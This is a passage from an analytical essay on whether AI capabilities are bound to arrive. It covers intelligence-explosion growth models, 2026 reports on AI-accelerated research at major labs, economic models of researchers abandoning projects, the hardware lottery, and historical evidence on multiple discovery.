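Dividing this by A gives the growth rate, which is proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves, which Eth and Davidson call a software intelligence explosion. If λ is less than β, the problems get harder faster than the research workforce grows, so the growth rate falls, but A still passes every threshold eventually.

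Past growth rates can be used to estimate which case applies. When the number of human researchers grows at a steady rate, the equation implies that A eventually grows λ/β times as fast, so λ/β is above 1 if software has improved faster than the research workforce has grown. Eth and Davidson compared the two rates and concluded that software probably has improved faster. One of their examples is image recognition, where the computing power needed to run a leading system at a given level of accuracy fell to one eighteenth between 2012 and 2017. Efficiency therefore doubled about every 15 months, and λ/β was above 1 unless the research workforce grew at least that fast.

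For the US economy, with λ = 1 and β = 3, the ratio λ/β is a third. For chips, with the same λ and a β of 0.2, it is 5. The dispute about an intelligence explosion is therefore partly about whether the ratio for AI software is closer to that for chips or that for the economy as a whole.

The estimate attributes all improvement in software to researchers. But researchers find better methods by running experiments, and the computing power available for these was also growing rapidly. If some of the improvement came from that added computing power, the true ratio is lower, and a fixed stock of hardware would hold progress back. Eth and Davidson treat limited hardware as one of two main obstacles to an explosion, the other being that training a new model can take months. They think both obstacles would slow progress without necessarily stopping the acceleration, because better methods also reduce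 the computing power needed for experiments and training. Their view is plausible but harder to test than the claim about past efficiency.

Efficiency is also easier to measure than capability. A system that recognises images with one eighteenth of the computing power has not gained a new ability. Researchers have been good at making known abilities require less computing power, but it remains unclear how much more research it would take to get from those abilities to a system that can do any remote job.

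Acceleration could also stall because people are still doing part of the work. Suppose a project takes a year, and half of that time goes to tasks that only people can do. Even if AI did the other half instantly, the project would still take six months. To speed research up tenfold, AI would have to take over tasks that now account for at least nine tenths of the time.

### The evidence from 2026

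Several laboratories have reported how much AI now contributes to their own research, and the reports disagree.

According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*, AI's share of Google's new code rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% by autumn 2025 and then to 75%, with human developers reviewing the results. Yet Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research and development as a whole. AI was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reported that the company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate and that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

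A steady index does not prove that AI labour was useless. Chip density also grew at a steady rate while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, because the problems were getting harder. AI may likewise have supplied the extra effort needed to keep the pace from falling at Google DeepMind, or writing code may never have been what held the research back. We can't tell which from the index alone.

Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded much more confident in an interview published on 29 November. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help scientists build their successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. This does not directly contradict the October report. AI could be a major factor in progress that is no faster than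 before, and the two statements came several weeks apart in a year of rapid change. Faster releases also don't necessarily mean faster progress, since a company can divide the same improvement among more models. The October finding should carry more weight because it came from a formal assessment of the question, while the later remark came with no published measurement.

The evidence on Anthropic comes mostly from outsiders and suggests the opposite. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, staff numbers, computing power and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

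METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main evidence was an index combining the results of many tests, on which scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and thought other causes had played a larger part in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, and that it saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

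Under Jones's equation, the growth rate can double only if effective research effort rises faster than the problems get harder. If the estimate is right, effort at Anthropic easily outpaced difficulty that year.

But the estimate is fragile. The acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the test scores, and including models from other companies reduced it to 1.4. The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, while many remote jobs consist largely of tasks that nobody has specified well. The news agency AP (2026) left this limit out of the opening of its report, which described Anthropic as developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year before.

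Readers also cannot check most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR states in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed this evidence on the grounds that publishing it could help competitors. METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic's public account was more cautious. In August it stated that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under 2 and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. In a separate document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed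 that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which examines how the company's researchers use coding agents and what they get from them, gives a more uneven picture. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. Some researchers ran up computing bills of as much as $23,000 a day for their agents, so AI labour can be expensive even where it is plentiful. OpenAI still considered people central to its research.

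Outside the AI companies, METR staff have found that public models are getting better at work relevant to AI research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are becoming harder to measure, which will make future claims of acceleration harder to check.

None of these results shows whether AI can come up with the new ideas a field needs once the easy ones are gone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a direct test by Epoch AI. The researchers chose a recent training technique that the tested models had never seen, in which a model learns from its earlier mistakes. They asked leading models to discover an improvement of their own that worked as well. The models ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and their best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's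 gain.

That is a single technique, and the next generation of models may do much better. But as long as people still supply most of the new ideas, AI labour can't fully make up for a shortage of human researchers. So Jones's ceiling still matters for any forecast beyond the growth of the present workforce.

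## Whether effort goes to the capability in question

AI research as a whole can grow while work on a particular capability shrinks. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted the papers that five leading AI conferences accepted each year. The total rose about eightfold, from 2,445 in 2017 to 19,800 in 2025. Fewer than 340 papers a year had "language model" among their keywords until 2022, but 3,720 did in 2025. Meanwhile, at ACL, the main conference on language processing, the number of papers on several older problems stopped growing or fell. These problems included correcting grammar and working out which meaning of a word a writer intends.

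*How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) also reports that the number of papers on some classical machine-learning topics fell between 2019–2021 and 2022–2024, including offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from recorded experience. Yet Khanbayov and Kurban found that the number of papers on this topic rose to 1.6 times its 2022 level. Such counts depend on how a program sorts papers into topics, so a small fall means little.

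The effort that matters for the hazard rate is the effort on one capability:

effort on the capability = total effort × share that goes to it

Suppose total effort grows 11% a year, which was Davidson's estimate of growth in the number of AI researchers, while the share going to some capability falls 12.6% a year. Effort on that capability then falls about 3% a year, since 1.11 × 0.874 is about 0.97. If the hazard rate starts at 1% a year and the work never gets harder, the chance of ever succeeding is about 28%. Rising difficulty gave the same result in the last row of the hazard table.

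A topic's falling share matters much less if the field grows faster than the share falls. If the field grows eightfold while the topic's share halves, the topic still ends up with four times as many papers.

### When researchers give up

People often leave a project because they have tried it and failed. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) analyses this decision mathematically. In its model, researchers divide their time between safe work, which has a known return, and a risky project that may be unworkable. A workable project produces successes at a constant rate per unit of effort, while an unworkable one never succeeds. Nobody knows which kind the project is, so each year of failure makes the researchers more pessimistic.

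Suppose a team starts out 50% confident that a project is workable, and the success rate is 0.2 a year if it is. The odds that the project is workable start at 1 to 1, and after t years of failure they have fallen to e^(−0.2t) to 1. If the team stops when its confidence reaches 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9, it quits after:

t = ln 9 / 0.2 ≈ 11 years

The chance that a workable project produces nothing in 11 years is e^(−0.2 × 11), or about 1/9, so the team abandons about one in nine workable projects. Quitting can still be sensible, because by then the project has only a 10% chance of ever working. In the hazard model, the cumulative hazard of a workable project stops growing at ln 9, or about 2.2, because the team quits.

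The 10% threshold depends on what else the team could be doing. Keller and colleagues showed that a team working alone should stop when its confidence falls to:

p* = μs / ((μ + 1)(g − s) + μs)

Here s is the yearly reward from the safe work, g is the average yearly reward from a workable project, and μ is the team's discount rate for future rewards divided by the success rate. With a discount rate of 5% a year, the threshold is 10% if the reward from a workable project is 2.8 times the reward from the safe work. The table covers other circumstances. For N teams that coordinate, μ + N replaces μ + 1 in the formula.

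| Situation | Confidence at which work stops | Total work before quitting | Chance of abandoning a workable project |
|---|---|---|---|
| One team | 10% | 11 team-years | 1 in 9 |
| One team, safe work pays twice as much | 33% | 3.5 team-years | 1 in 2 |
| Ten teams, each acting in its own interest | 10% | 11 team-years | 1 in 9 |
| Ten teams that coordinate | 1.3% | 21.5 team-years | 1 in 74 |

A boom in one part of AI can therefore lead teams to abandon projects in another, even if nothing about those projects has changed. When the safe work yields twice as much, the team gives up after 3.5 years instead of 11 and abandons half of all workable projects. If the safe work yielded more than a workable project, nobody would work on the project even if they knew it would succeed.

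Adding teams doesn't necessarily help either. In the model, every team sees the others' results and can adopt any success, so each has a reason to let the others do the risky work. If all the teams follow the same strategy, ten do no more work together than one would alone, and their chance of success is the same. Keller and colleagues also found arrangements in which teams take shorter and shorter turns and do almost as much work as coordinated teams would, though more slowly.

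AI companies share less than the teams in this model, and a company that succeeds can keep much of the reward, so they have less reason to wait for others. But competing companies may still neglect some research. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos, 2020) reviews economic models of how firms choose their own research projects. In one, firms crowd into the areas with the highest expected returns and leave other problems unsolved. In another, they race towards whatever pays soonest, even when a different line of research would be worth more in the long run.

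### When someone tries again

The 1 in 9 figure assumes that nobody returns to the project. Suppose later researchers restart it with the original 50% confidence, perhaps because they don't know about the earlier failures. A workable project then has a 1 in 81 chance of failing in two rounds and a 1 in 729 chance of failing in three. If people kept making fresh attempts forever, a workable project would be certain to succeed.

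Researchers who take the earlier failures into account would start at 10%, where the previous team stopped, so they would need a new reason to try, such as better tools. If new tools made each year of work on a workable project five times as likely to succeed, the stopping threshold would drop from 10% to about 0.4%. Work would resume for up to another 3.4 years, and only 1 in 273 workable projects would fail both times. If the same tools also made the safe work yield five times as much, a team would still resume, but it would abandon 1 in 38 workable projects.

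A partial success can also bring people back. This cannot happen in the 2005 model, because a single success proves that the project is workable. In the model in *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits* (2010), one team's results can persuade others to return. A pioneer may then persist longer than it would alone, if it expects to benefit from the work the others would do.

### Crowding in large fields

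In real fields, researchers also work on what already gets attention. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They argue that when too many papers appear at once, readers interpret the rest through famous work, and new ideas compete so hard that none gets enough attention to spread.

Their results fit this account. They compared each field's 50 most-cited papers with the next year's list. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.25 in fields with 1,000 new papers a year and 0.74 in fields with 100,000, so the leading papers changed much less in large fields. They also measured how disruptive each paper was, meaning how far later researchers cited it without citing the older work it built on. In fields with 1,000 papers a year, 8.8% of papers ranked among the most disruptive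 5% of the dataset, compared with 0.6% in fields with 100,000.

These percentages imply about 88 highly disruptive papers a year in the smaller fields and 600 in the larger ones. Larger fields therefore still produce more new directions, but a hundredfold increase in papers brings only about seven times as many. Chu and Evans could not rule out other causes, though field size still mattered after they accounted for time. Also, citations measure attention, and an idea can survive for years with little attention.

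The evidence on AI research itself has become stronger since 2020. Klinger and colleagues took 1.84 million papers posted online up to August 2020, picked out those about AI, and used a program to identify their topics. They measured diversity in several ways, including how evenly the papers were spread across topics and how different the topics were from one another. On the measures that accounted for concentration, diversity rose sharply after 2012 and stagnated from 2017, but did not clearly fall.

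Papers with authors from companies covered a narrower range of topics than other papers. They concentrated on deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, and dealt less with other methods and with uses in health. Research at some leading American universities also had a narrow range, though the estimates for individual institutions were imprecise.

*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the wording and technical terms of randomly paired papers overlapped, using 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. Physics and mathematics papers were about as varied in 2025 as in 2015. Computer science papers became steadily more alike, starting long before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute this change to the field's concentration on deep learning and generative AI. However, average similarity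 also rises when many newcomers join one topic, even if no other topic loses researchers.

AI tools may also affect which problems scientists choose in other fields. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu, Evans and colleagues, 2026), mentioned earlier, covers 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, leaving out computer science and mathematics. In more than 70% of over 200 subfields, papers that used AI covered a narrower range of topics than papers that did not. Papers that built on the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests that they shared a starting point without developing a new field together.

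A difference of 4.63% is small, and AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, so the study doesn't show that science as a whole has narrowed. Hao and colleagues also say they cannot fully establish that AI caused the difference. Their most useful finding is that funding priorities and a topic's popularity explained almost none of the clustering of AI papers, while the amount of available data seemed to matter a lot. If that is right, AI tools will help least with problems that have little data.

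More capable AI might reverse the pattern. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes models by the economist Joshua Gans in which limited AI makes it easier to work in well-understood areas, so scientists do more work there. They turn to more novel questions only once AI is good enough at filling the gaps between known results. This result is theoretical, and nobody knows how good AI would have to be.

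### Neural networks and the hardware lottery

Neural networks are the best-known example in AI of a neglected method that came back. According to *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020), researchers invented backpropagation, the standard way to calculate how to adjust a network's connections, in 1963 and reinvented it in 1976 and 1988. They combined it with a network design suited to images in 1989. But from the 1960s to the mid-1980s, most mainstream researchers worked on symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and stored facts. The field did not widely accept deep neural networks until about three decades after the main ideas were in place.

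Hooker attributes this to what she calls the hardware lottery, in which an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Ordinary processors handled instructions largely one after another and moved data to and from memory through a narrow channel. A deep neural network needs an enormous number of simple multiplications, most of which a computer could do at the same time. Engineers built specialised machines in the 1980s and 1990s, but most of those that worked suited logic programs better than neural networks. Others were too expensive to keep improving without a consumer market. The popular programming languages of the time, LISP and Prolog, were also good for symbolic AI but awkward for neural networks.

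The solution was graphics processors, or GPUs, which were developed for video games. They do many simple calculations at once, and in the 2000s researchers began using them to train neural networks. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

In the model of giving up, the revival of neural networks is a case of better tools raising the success rate of an abandoned project. It supports the inevitability argument, because progress made for a different purpose revived a neglected method. But the revival also involved luck, since the chips that millions of people bought for better graphics happened to suit neural networks. It also relied on the few researchers who had kept working on the method.

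We know this story because the method succeeded, so it doesn't show how many good methods were never revived. Hooker admits it is hard to know which failed ideas would have worked on different hardware. Reviving an idea can also take a very long time. The British inventor Charles Babbage designed a general-purpose computer in 1837 but could not get parts made precisely enough to build it. Other people rediscovered its main principles about a century later, as has happened repeatedly in the history of invention.

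AI chips may now be holding back research ideas that don't suit them. Hooker's example is capsule networks, a 2017 image-recognition design meant to cope better with objects seen from different angles. They ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and specialised AI chips, which companies had designed around matrix multiplication. A new generation of chips typically cost $30 million to $80 million and took two to three years to develop, so few people would pay for one just to test an unproven idea.

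*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about the transformer, the design behind most language models. Chips built for transformers could discourage work on text diffusion, which produces a passage by refining all of it in stages. Researchers still work on alternatives to transformers, though. State space models, for example, need less computation to process long texts, and Khanbayov and Kurban counted 42 papers on them in 2025, up from 11 in 2024.

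The hardware lottery is mainly about methods, while the inevitability argument is about capabilities. Capsule networks never became the standard way to recognise images, but computers became very good at it anyway. If the available hardware doesn't suit one method, that stops a capability only if no other method can provide it.

### Do neglected capabilities become cheap enough?

As Bostrom argues, general progress may eventually make a neglected capability so easy to develop that a tiny effort is enough. But this requires every large part of the cost to fall. Suppose a capability would cost $1 billion to develop today, and the cost halves every three years. It falls to about $1 million after 30 years and about $1,000 after 60, when a hobbyist could pay for it. If $200 million of the original cost is for something that general progress doesn't make cheaper, though, the price never drops below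 $200 million, and somebody still has to want the capability enough to pay that.

The reply works well for capabilities that are by-products of general systems. The number of papers on grammar correction at ACL has stopped growing, probably in part because language models already correct grammar well. Companies trained those models to do many things with text, and the ability to correct grammar came from that general training. For capabilities like this, a fall in dedicated research can mean that the problem is largely solved.

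The argument for inevitability also works well when many methods lead to the same capability. Suppose there are five workable methods, and researchers have a 1 in 9 chance of abandoning each. If those decisions are independent, they abandon all five only about once in 59,000 cases. A boom in some other kind of AI would make this more likely, because it gives researchers a reason to leave all five at once. If it raised the chance of abandoning each method to 1 in 2, and the decisions were otherwise independent, they would abandon all five once in 32 cases.

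Many companies would pay for a system that can do any remote job, and several kinds of AI research contribute to building one. General-purpose models already complete some freelance projects without anyone building a separate system for each profession. Lack of effort is therefore a weak reason to doubt that this system will arrive. It could still leave some jobs uncovered, since "any remote job" includes rare jobs that few companies care about.

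AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a direct test of what researchers do when a task becomes easier and less expensive. Finding a protein's shape by experiment can be slow and expensive, so many proteins had no known structure. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research on those proteins rose by 15% to 40% relative to proteins whose structure was already known. The predictions drew effort to neglected proteins, but they found no sign so far that early drug development had followed. That may take more time, or the predictions may not have removed the costs that matter most to drug companies.

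The reply is much weaker for capabilities that nobody wants, because even a tiny effort requires somebody to care a little. An AI system that plays a forgotten village card game at championship level might cost almost nothing to build, but someone still has to want one. A general game-playing system might already be able to learn the game, in which case the capability would exist without anyone noticing. But if championship play needs its own training, someone has to write down the rules and start the training, which is impossible if everyone who knew the rules has died.

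A similar problem applies to capabilities that nobody has thought of, because people can't choose an option they haven't imagined, even if it costs little. AI systems can now propose research ideas by the hundred thousand, which makes capabilities less likely to stay overlooked. But Tang and Yang found that those ideas were more similar to one another than the ideas in human papers were, so generating more of them may still leave the same capabilities overlooked.

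The reply fails most clearly when a capability needs one large project whose cost doesn't fall. For example, training an AI system to predict from a newborn's genes and home life whether the child will have dementia at eighty might take detailed records of many people from birth to old age. If nobody had such records, cheaper chips and better training methods would reduce the cost of building the model but wouldn't shorten the eighty years of data collection. Somebody would have to start the project, and others would have to keep paying for it for decades without knowing whether the predictions would work.

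## What the history of invention shows

When one team gives up on a project, another may already be working on it. On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed papers describing an almost identical design the same day. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the process still used to produce the world's aluminium. Sociologists call such cases multiple discoveries, or multiples. These cases are the main historical evidence for the inevitability argument, because if two people found something independently, it would still have been found without one of them.

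In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 "multiples", discoveries and inventions made independently by two or more people. It includes calculus, which Newton and Leibniz both developed, and sunspots, which four astronomers reported around 1611. Robert Merton, also a sociologist, later went further and argued that multiples are the normal pattern in science, and that "singletons", discoveries made by only one person, are what need a special explanation. He thought many singletons would have been multiples if others working on the same problem had not stopped when the discovery was published. One of the more plausible arguments for Merton's view, according to the historian John Hedley Brooke, is that scientists hurry to publish because they expect a rival to get there first.

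Merton (1963) argued in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators turn their attention to the problem. He added that historians usually know who solved a problem but not how many others tried and failed, so nobody can say how many researchers it takes to make a solution likely. He warned that if funders cut the number of researchers to avoid duplicated work, the discovery might become "anything but inevitable", at least for a while.

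### The tech tree

Barnett and colleagues build on Merton in their essay from Mechanize. They describe technology as a "tech tree", in which each invention depends on earlier ones. For example, nobody could make a telescope before people knew how to grind lenses. They argue that people discover this tree rather than design it, so humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever it chooses. In their account, economic incentives provide the attention that Merton's second condition requires.

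Besides multiples, their main evidence is that isolated societies end up with similar technologies. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years. Yet both had irrigated farms, cities laid out in grids, currency, monumental stone buildings and professional armies.

The two societies look less alike if we also list what the Aztecs lacked. They had no iron tools and no wheeled vehicles, although craftsmen in the region had been putting wheels on small clay animals for centuries. A common explanation for the lack of vehicles is that the Aztecs had no horses or oxen to pull them. This fits the idea of a tech tree, since carts are less useful without animals, but it doesn't explain why archaeologists have found no sign of wheelbarrows, which need no animal. A society can apparently have all the parts of a useful device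 and still not build it for centuries. The Spanish conquest ended the Aztecs' isolation, so nobody can know whether they would eventually have built a wheelbarrow.

Barnett and colleagues also apply the idea to AI. They infer from the revenue of NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, that there was not enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 until around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, only two years later.

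The 2020 date depends on the training methods of the time, though. Researchers had neglected neural networks for decades, as Hooker described, and if they had found better methods sooner, they might have needed less computing power. NVIDIA's revenue also came partly from companies that were already buying chips for AI, so demand for such models helped create the computing power. GPT-4 is a good example of how quickly companies can act when they want a capability and know roughly how to get it, but it is weaker evidence about capabilities that nobody is paying for yet.

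### How often inventors duplicate one another

Even a very long list of multiples can't show how common they are, because it leaves out inventions that had only one inventor. Brian Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, a post on his site Construction Physics, avoided this problem by starting from a Wikipedia timeline of inventions. He took about 190 major ones from between 1800 and 1970 and checked whether each had more than one inventor.

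He found some kind of multiple effort behind 105 of them, or 55%. In 72 cases, or 38%, more than one effort succeeded or nearly succeeded. Seven people in four countries discovered stainless steel without knowing of one another. Inventors in England and Scotland made more than 30 attempts at a mechanical reaper before Cyrus McCormick first operated his in 1831. The rate of multiple efforts did not change much over the period, and it was similar for mechanical, chemical and electrical inventions.

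The figure of 105 includes cases where the rival only described a mechanism that could plausibly have worked. For example, the physicist Julius Lilienfeld patented an idea for a transistor in 1926, but he almost certainly could not have built a working one with the materials available. Bell Labs applied for its own patent 22 years later. Potter tried to leave out copies, such as Thomas Hancock's process for vulcanising rubber, which Hancock apparently developed only after studying a sample of Charles Goodyear's rubber. In many cases Potter could not be sure whether the inventors had worked independently, and he generally accepted what historians had written.

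A typical piece of research is much less likely to have a rival. *How common is independent discovery?*, by Matt Clancy, reviews several attempts to measure this. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said that someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through their projects on average, someone else gets the result first in about 2.5% of projects. Hill and Stein found a similar rate, 2.9%, for studies of protein structures between 1999 and 2017. The rate for patents was far lower. Between 1998 and 2014, the US patent office decided 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first, which is about 0.02% of the patents from a period of similar length.

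Clancy calculated what would happen if a scientist dropped an idea for a paper, taking 2–3% as a plausible chance that someone else would publish it in the time a project takes. If a project takes a year, the chance that nobody has published the idea after 20 years is between 0.97^20 and 0.98^20, or 54% to 67%. Clancy suggests the yearly chance of publication might be closer to 10% for an important idea, which would reduce the chance that it is still unpublished after 20 years to 0.9^20, or 12%.

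These figures assume a constant hazard rate, so someone would eventually publish every dropped idea. At 2–3% a year, half would be published within 23 to 34 years and about 87% to 95% within a century. But 2–3% is an average, and the rate may differ between ideas. If a quarter of the ideas had a 10% chance each year and the rest had none, the average would still be 2.5%, but three quarters would never be published.

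Potter's rate is so much higher partly because he looked only at historically important inventions, and important problems attract more people. In Hill and Stein's data, the most popular group of related proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Historians also write more about famous inventions, so they are more likely to have recorded rival inventors.

The two studies also counted different things. Potter included failed attempts and efforts decades apart, while Clancy's 2–3% covers only rivals working at about the same time. At 2.5% a year, 38% of ideas would have a second discoverer within about 19 years. So even ordinary ideas could match Potter's rate for multiple successes if someone searched over a long enough period.

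### Science behind closed borders

Merton's claim about singletons is hard to test because researchers rarely set out to repeat a published discovery. Unpublished discoveries avoid this problem. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, an introduction to Merton's work, recounts that the British scientist Henry Cavendish left many of his discoveries unpublished and that other people later made them again. Cavendish's papers survived, so historians could compare them with the later discoveries.

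The First World War also kept scientists from learning about one another's results. Journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations that went to papers from the other side fell by 85%. Clancy describes a study by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, which found that the titles of the two sides' papers became less alike with each year of the war. If scientific research followed a fixed path, the two sides should have kept working on similar topics. But titles are only a rough guide to what scientists discovered, and a few years of divergence can't show whether either side would have missed anything permanently.

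The Cold War divided scientists for much longer. Andrey Kolmogorov and his student Vladimir Arnold led Soviet mathematicians into areas where Americans did much less work. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked every American who might have known the answer. When contact resumed, he asked a Soviet colleague and learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems.

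Yet mathematicians on the two sides also made some of the same discoveries. Whitty (2014), in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*, gives the example of Cook's theorem, a result fundamental to the study of which problems computers can solve quickly. Stephen Cook published it in 1971 while working in Canada, and Leonid Levin found it independently in the Soviet Union.

If Clancy's 2–3% applied to every idea, most Soviet discoveries should have been unknown in the United States, and American mathematics should have gained a lot when the Soviet Union collapsed. But the total number of papers and the citations to them changed little. The most important ideas may already have reached the United States, or mathematicians in both countries may have found them independently. Clancy concludes that if history were run again, the major scientific and technical ideas would probably be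 much the same, but the smaller ones that build on them would differ.

### The apples that nobody picks

All these studies look only at things that somebody found. Even Potter's list, which does not favour multiples, includes only inventions that worked. Many alchemists independently tried to turn lead into gold, but none succeeded, so their attempts could not affect his results.

In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian of science Derek de Solla Price used an example to show how many discoveries can be made more than once while many others are missed. In it, 1,000 blindfolded people each reach at random for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. The chance that one person misses a particular apple is 999/1,000, so the chance that everyone misses it is (999/1,000)^1,000, or about 0.368. On average, about 368 apples stay on the tree, even though there is one person for every apple.

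The Poisson distribution gives the chance that exactly k people reach for the same apple:

P(k) = λ^k e^(−λ) / k!

Here λ, the average number of people per apple, is 1, and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k.

| People reaching for the apple | Expected number of apples |
|---|---|
| None | 368 |
| One | 368 |
| Two | 184 |
| Three | 61 |
| Four or more | 19 |

Two or more people reach for each of 264 apples, but more than a third of all the apples are still on the tree. Someone who saw only those 264 might wrongly conclude that every apple was bound to be picked.

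In the late 1970s the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton used the Poisson distribution to study real multiples, which are discoveries made independently by two or more people. He argued that they could result from chance if many people try to make discoveries and each has a small probability of success. On this view, the same process would give some discoveries two or three discoverers and others none, so having two discoverers does not show that a discovery was inevitable.

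Discoverers are spread less evenly across real discoveries than people are across Price's apples. In *Is Science Inevitable?* (2025), Li, Lin and Wu examined Merton's list of 264 multiples, Simonton's list of 1,434, records of protein structures and a sample of influential papers. In all four, discoveries with many discoverers were more common than a Poisson distribution predicts. Stainless steel, for example, had seven discoverers. With an average of one person per apple, only about one apple in 12,000 would have seven or more people reaching for it.

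More apples stay on the tree when people favor some branches over others. Suppose 950 of the 1,000 people reach for the 500 lowest apples and only 50 reach for the 500 highest. About 527 apples will remain, 75 of them low and 452 high. If 4,000 more people arrive and all reach for the low apples, they will almost certainly clear the low branches, but the 452 high apples will still be there. Five times as many people will have reduced the number of missed apples by only 14%.

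Persistence helps more. If 50 people reached for the high apples every year, about 68 of the 500 would be left after 20 years, and eventually none. But if nobody reached for them, all 500 would stay on the tree, however many people picked the low ones.

Li and colleagues conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right intellectual conditions. This goes too far, because their data include only breakthroughs that happened. Their test for multiples is also loose. In the sample of papers, they counted breakthroughs as a multiple if later researchers cited them in place of the same earlier work. One of their examples is the structure of DNA, which they say Franklin and Gosling proposed independently of Watson and Crick, even though Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's data.

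Another problem is the citation index they used to identify breakthroughs. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, showed that it can fail for simultaneous discoveries. If two papers announce the same breakthrough and one cites the other, that one citation can move a paper from the highest possible score to the lowest. They developed a measure that avoids this and looked at the ten landmark papers on which it disagreed most with the old index. All ten were part of a simultaneous breakthrough. However, they counted breakthroughs that the same authors had split between two papers, so not all of these cases are evidence of independent discovery.

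### Inventions that came late

Some inventions arrived long after people could have made them. In *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?*, Crawford (2022) advises checking first that the invention was technically possible and had a market. If either condition was missing, there is no delay to explain.

In 1817 the German inventor Karl von Drais built an early bicycle, a wooden machine with two wheels, one behind the other, which the rider steered with the front wheel and pushed along with his feet. It had no pedals, chain or rubber tyres, and craftsmen had been making wooden wheels for thousands of years, so a good wheelwright could probably have built one in 1700. Bad roads and a lack of customers may explain much of the delay.

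Gregor Mendel worked out the laws of heredity by crossing pea plants and presented his results in 1865, but hardly anyone saw their importance. In 1900 three botanists, Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich von Tschermak, reported similar findings within months of one another. The rediscovery supports Merton, since the neglect of Mendel's work did not keep the laws hidden for good. But the rediscovery took 35 years, even though the experiments required little more than a garden, patience and careful counting.

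Late inventions are consistent with the inevitability argument, because they did arrive. But they show that a useful invention can be within reach and still be unlikely to appear in any given year. We also know only about the ones that somebody eventually made. A device that people could have built in 1700 but still haven't thought of would not be on any list of late inventions.

### Capabilities that many people want, and those that few would look for

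Many companies want to build a system that can do any remote job, so such a system is more like the telephone than a typical scientific paper. If it is reachable, probably no single company is essential. Suppose ten laboratories each have an independent hazard rate of 1% a year for building it. Their combined rate is 10%, so the chance that at least one succeeds reaches 50% after 6.9 years. If one laboratory quits, this takes 7.7 years. That supports Amodei's claim that if one company held back, others would get there nearly as fast. The delay would be longer if that company were far ahead. If it accounted for half of the combined rate, its departure would double the wait to almost 14 years.

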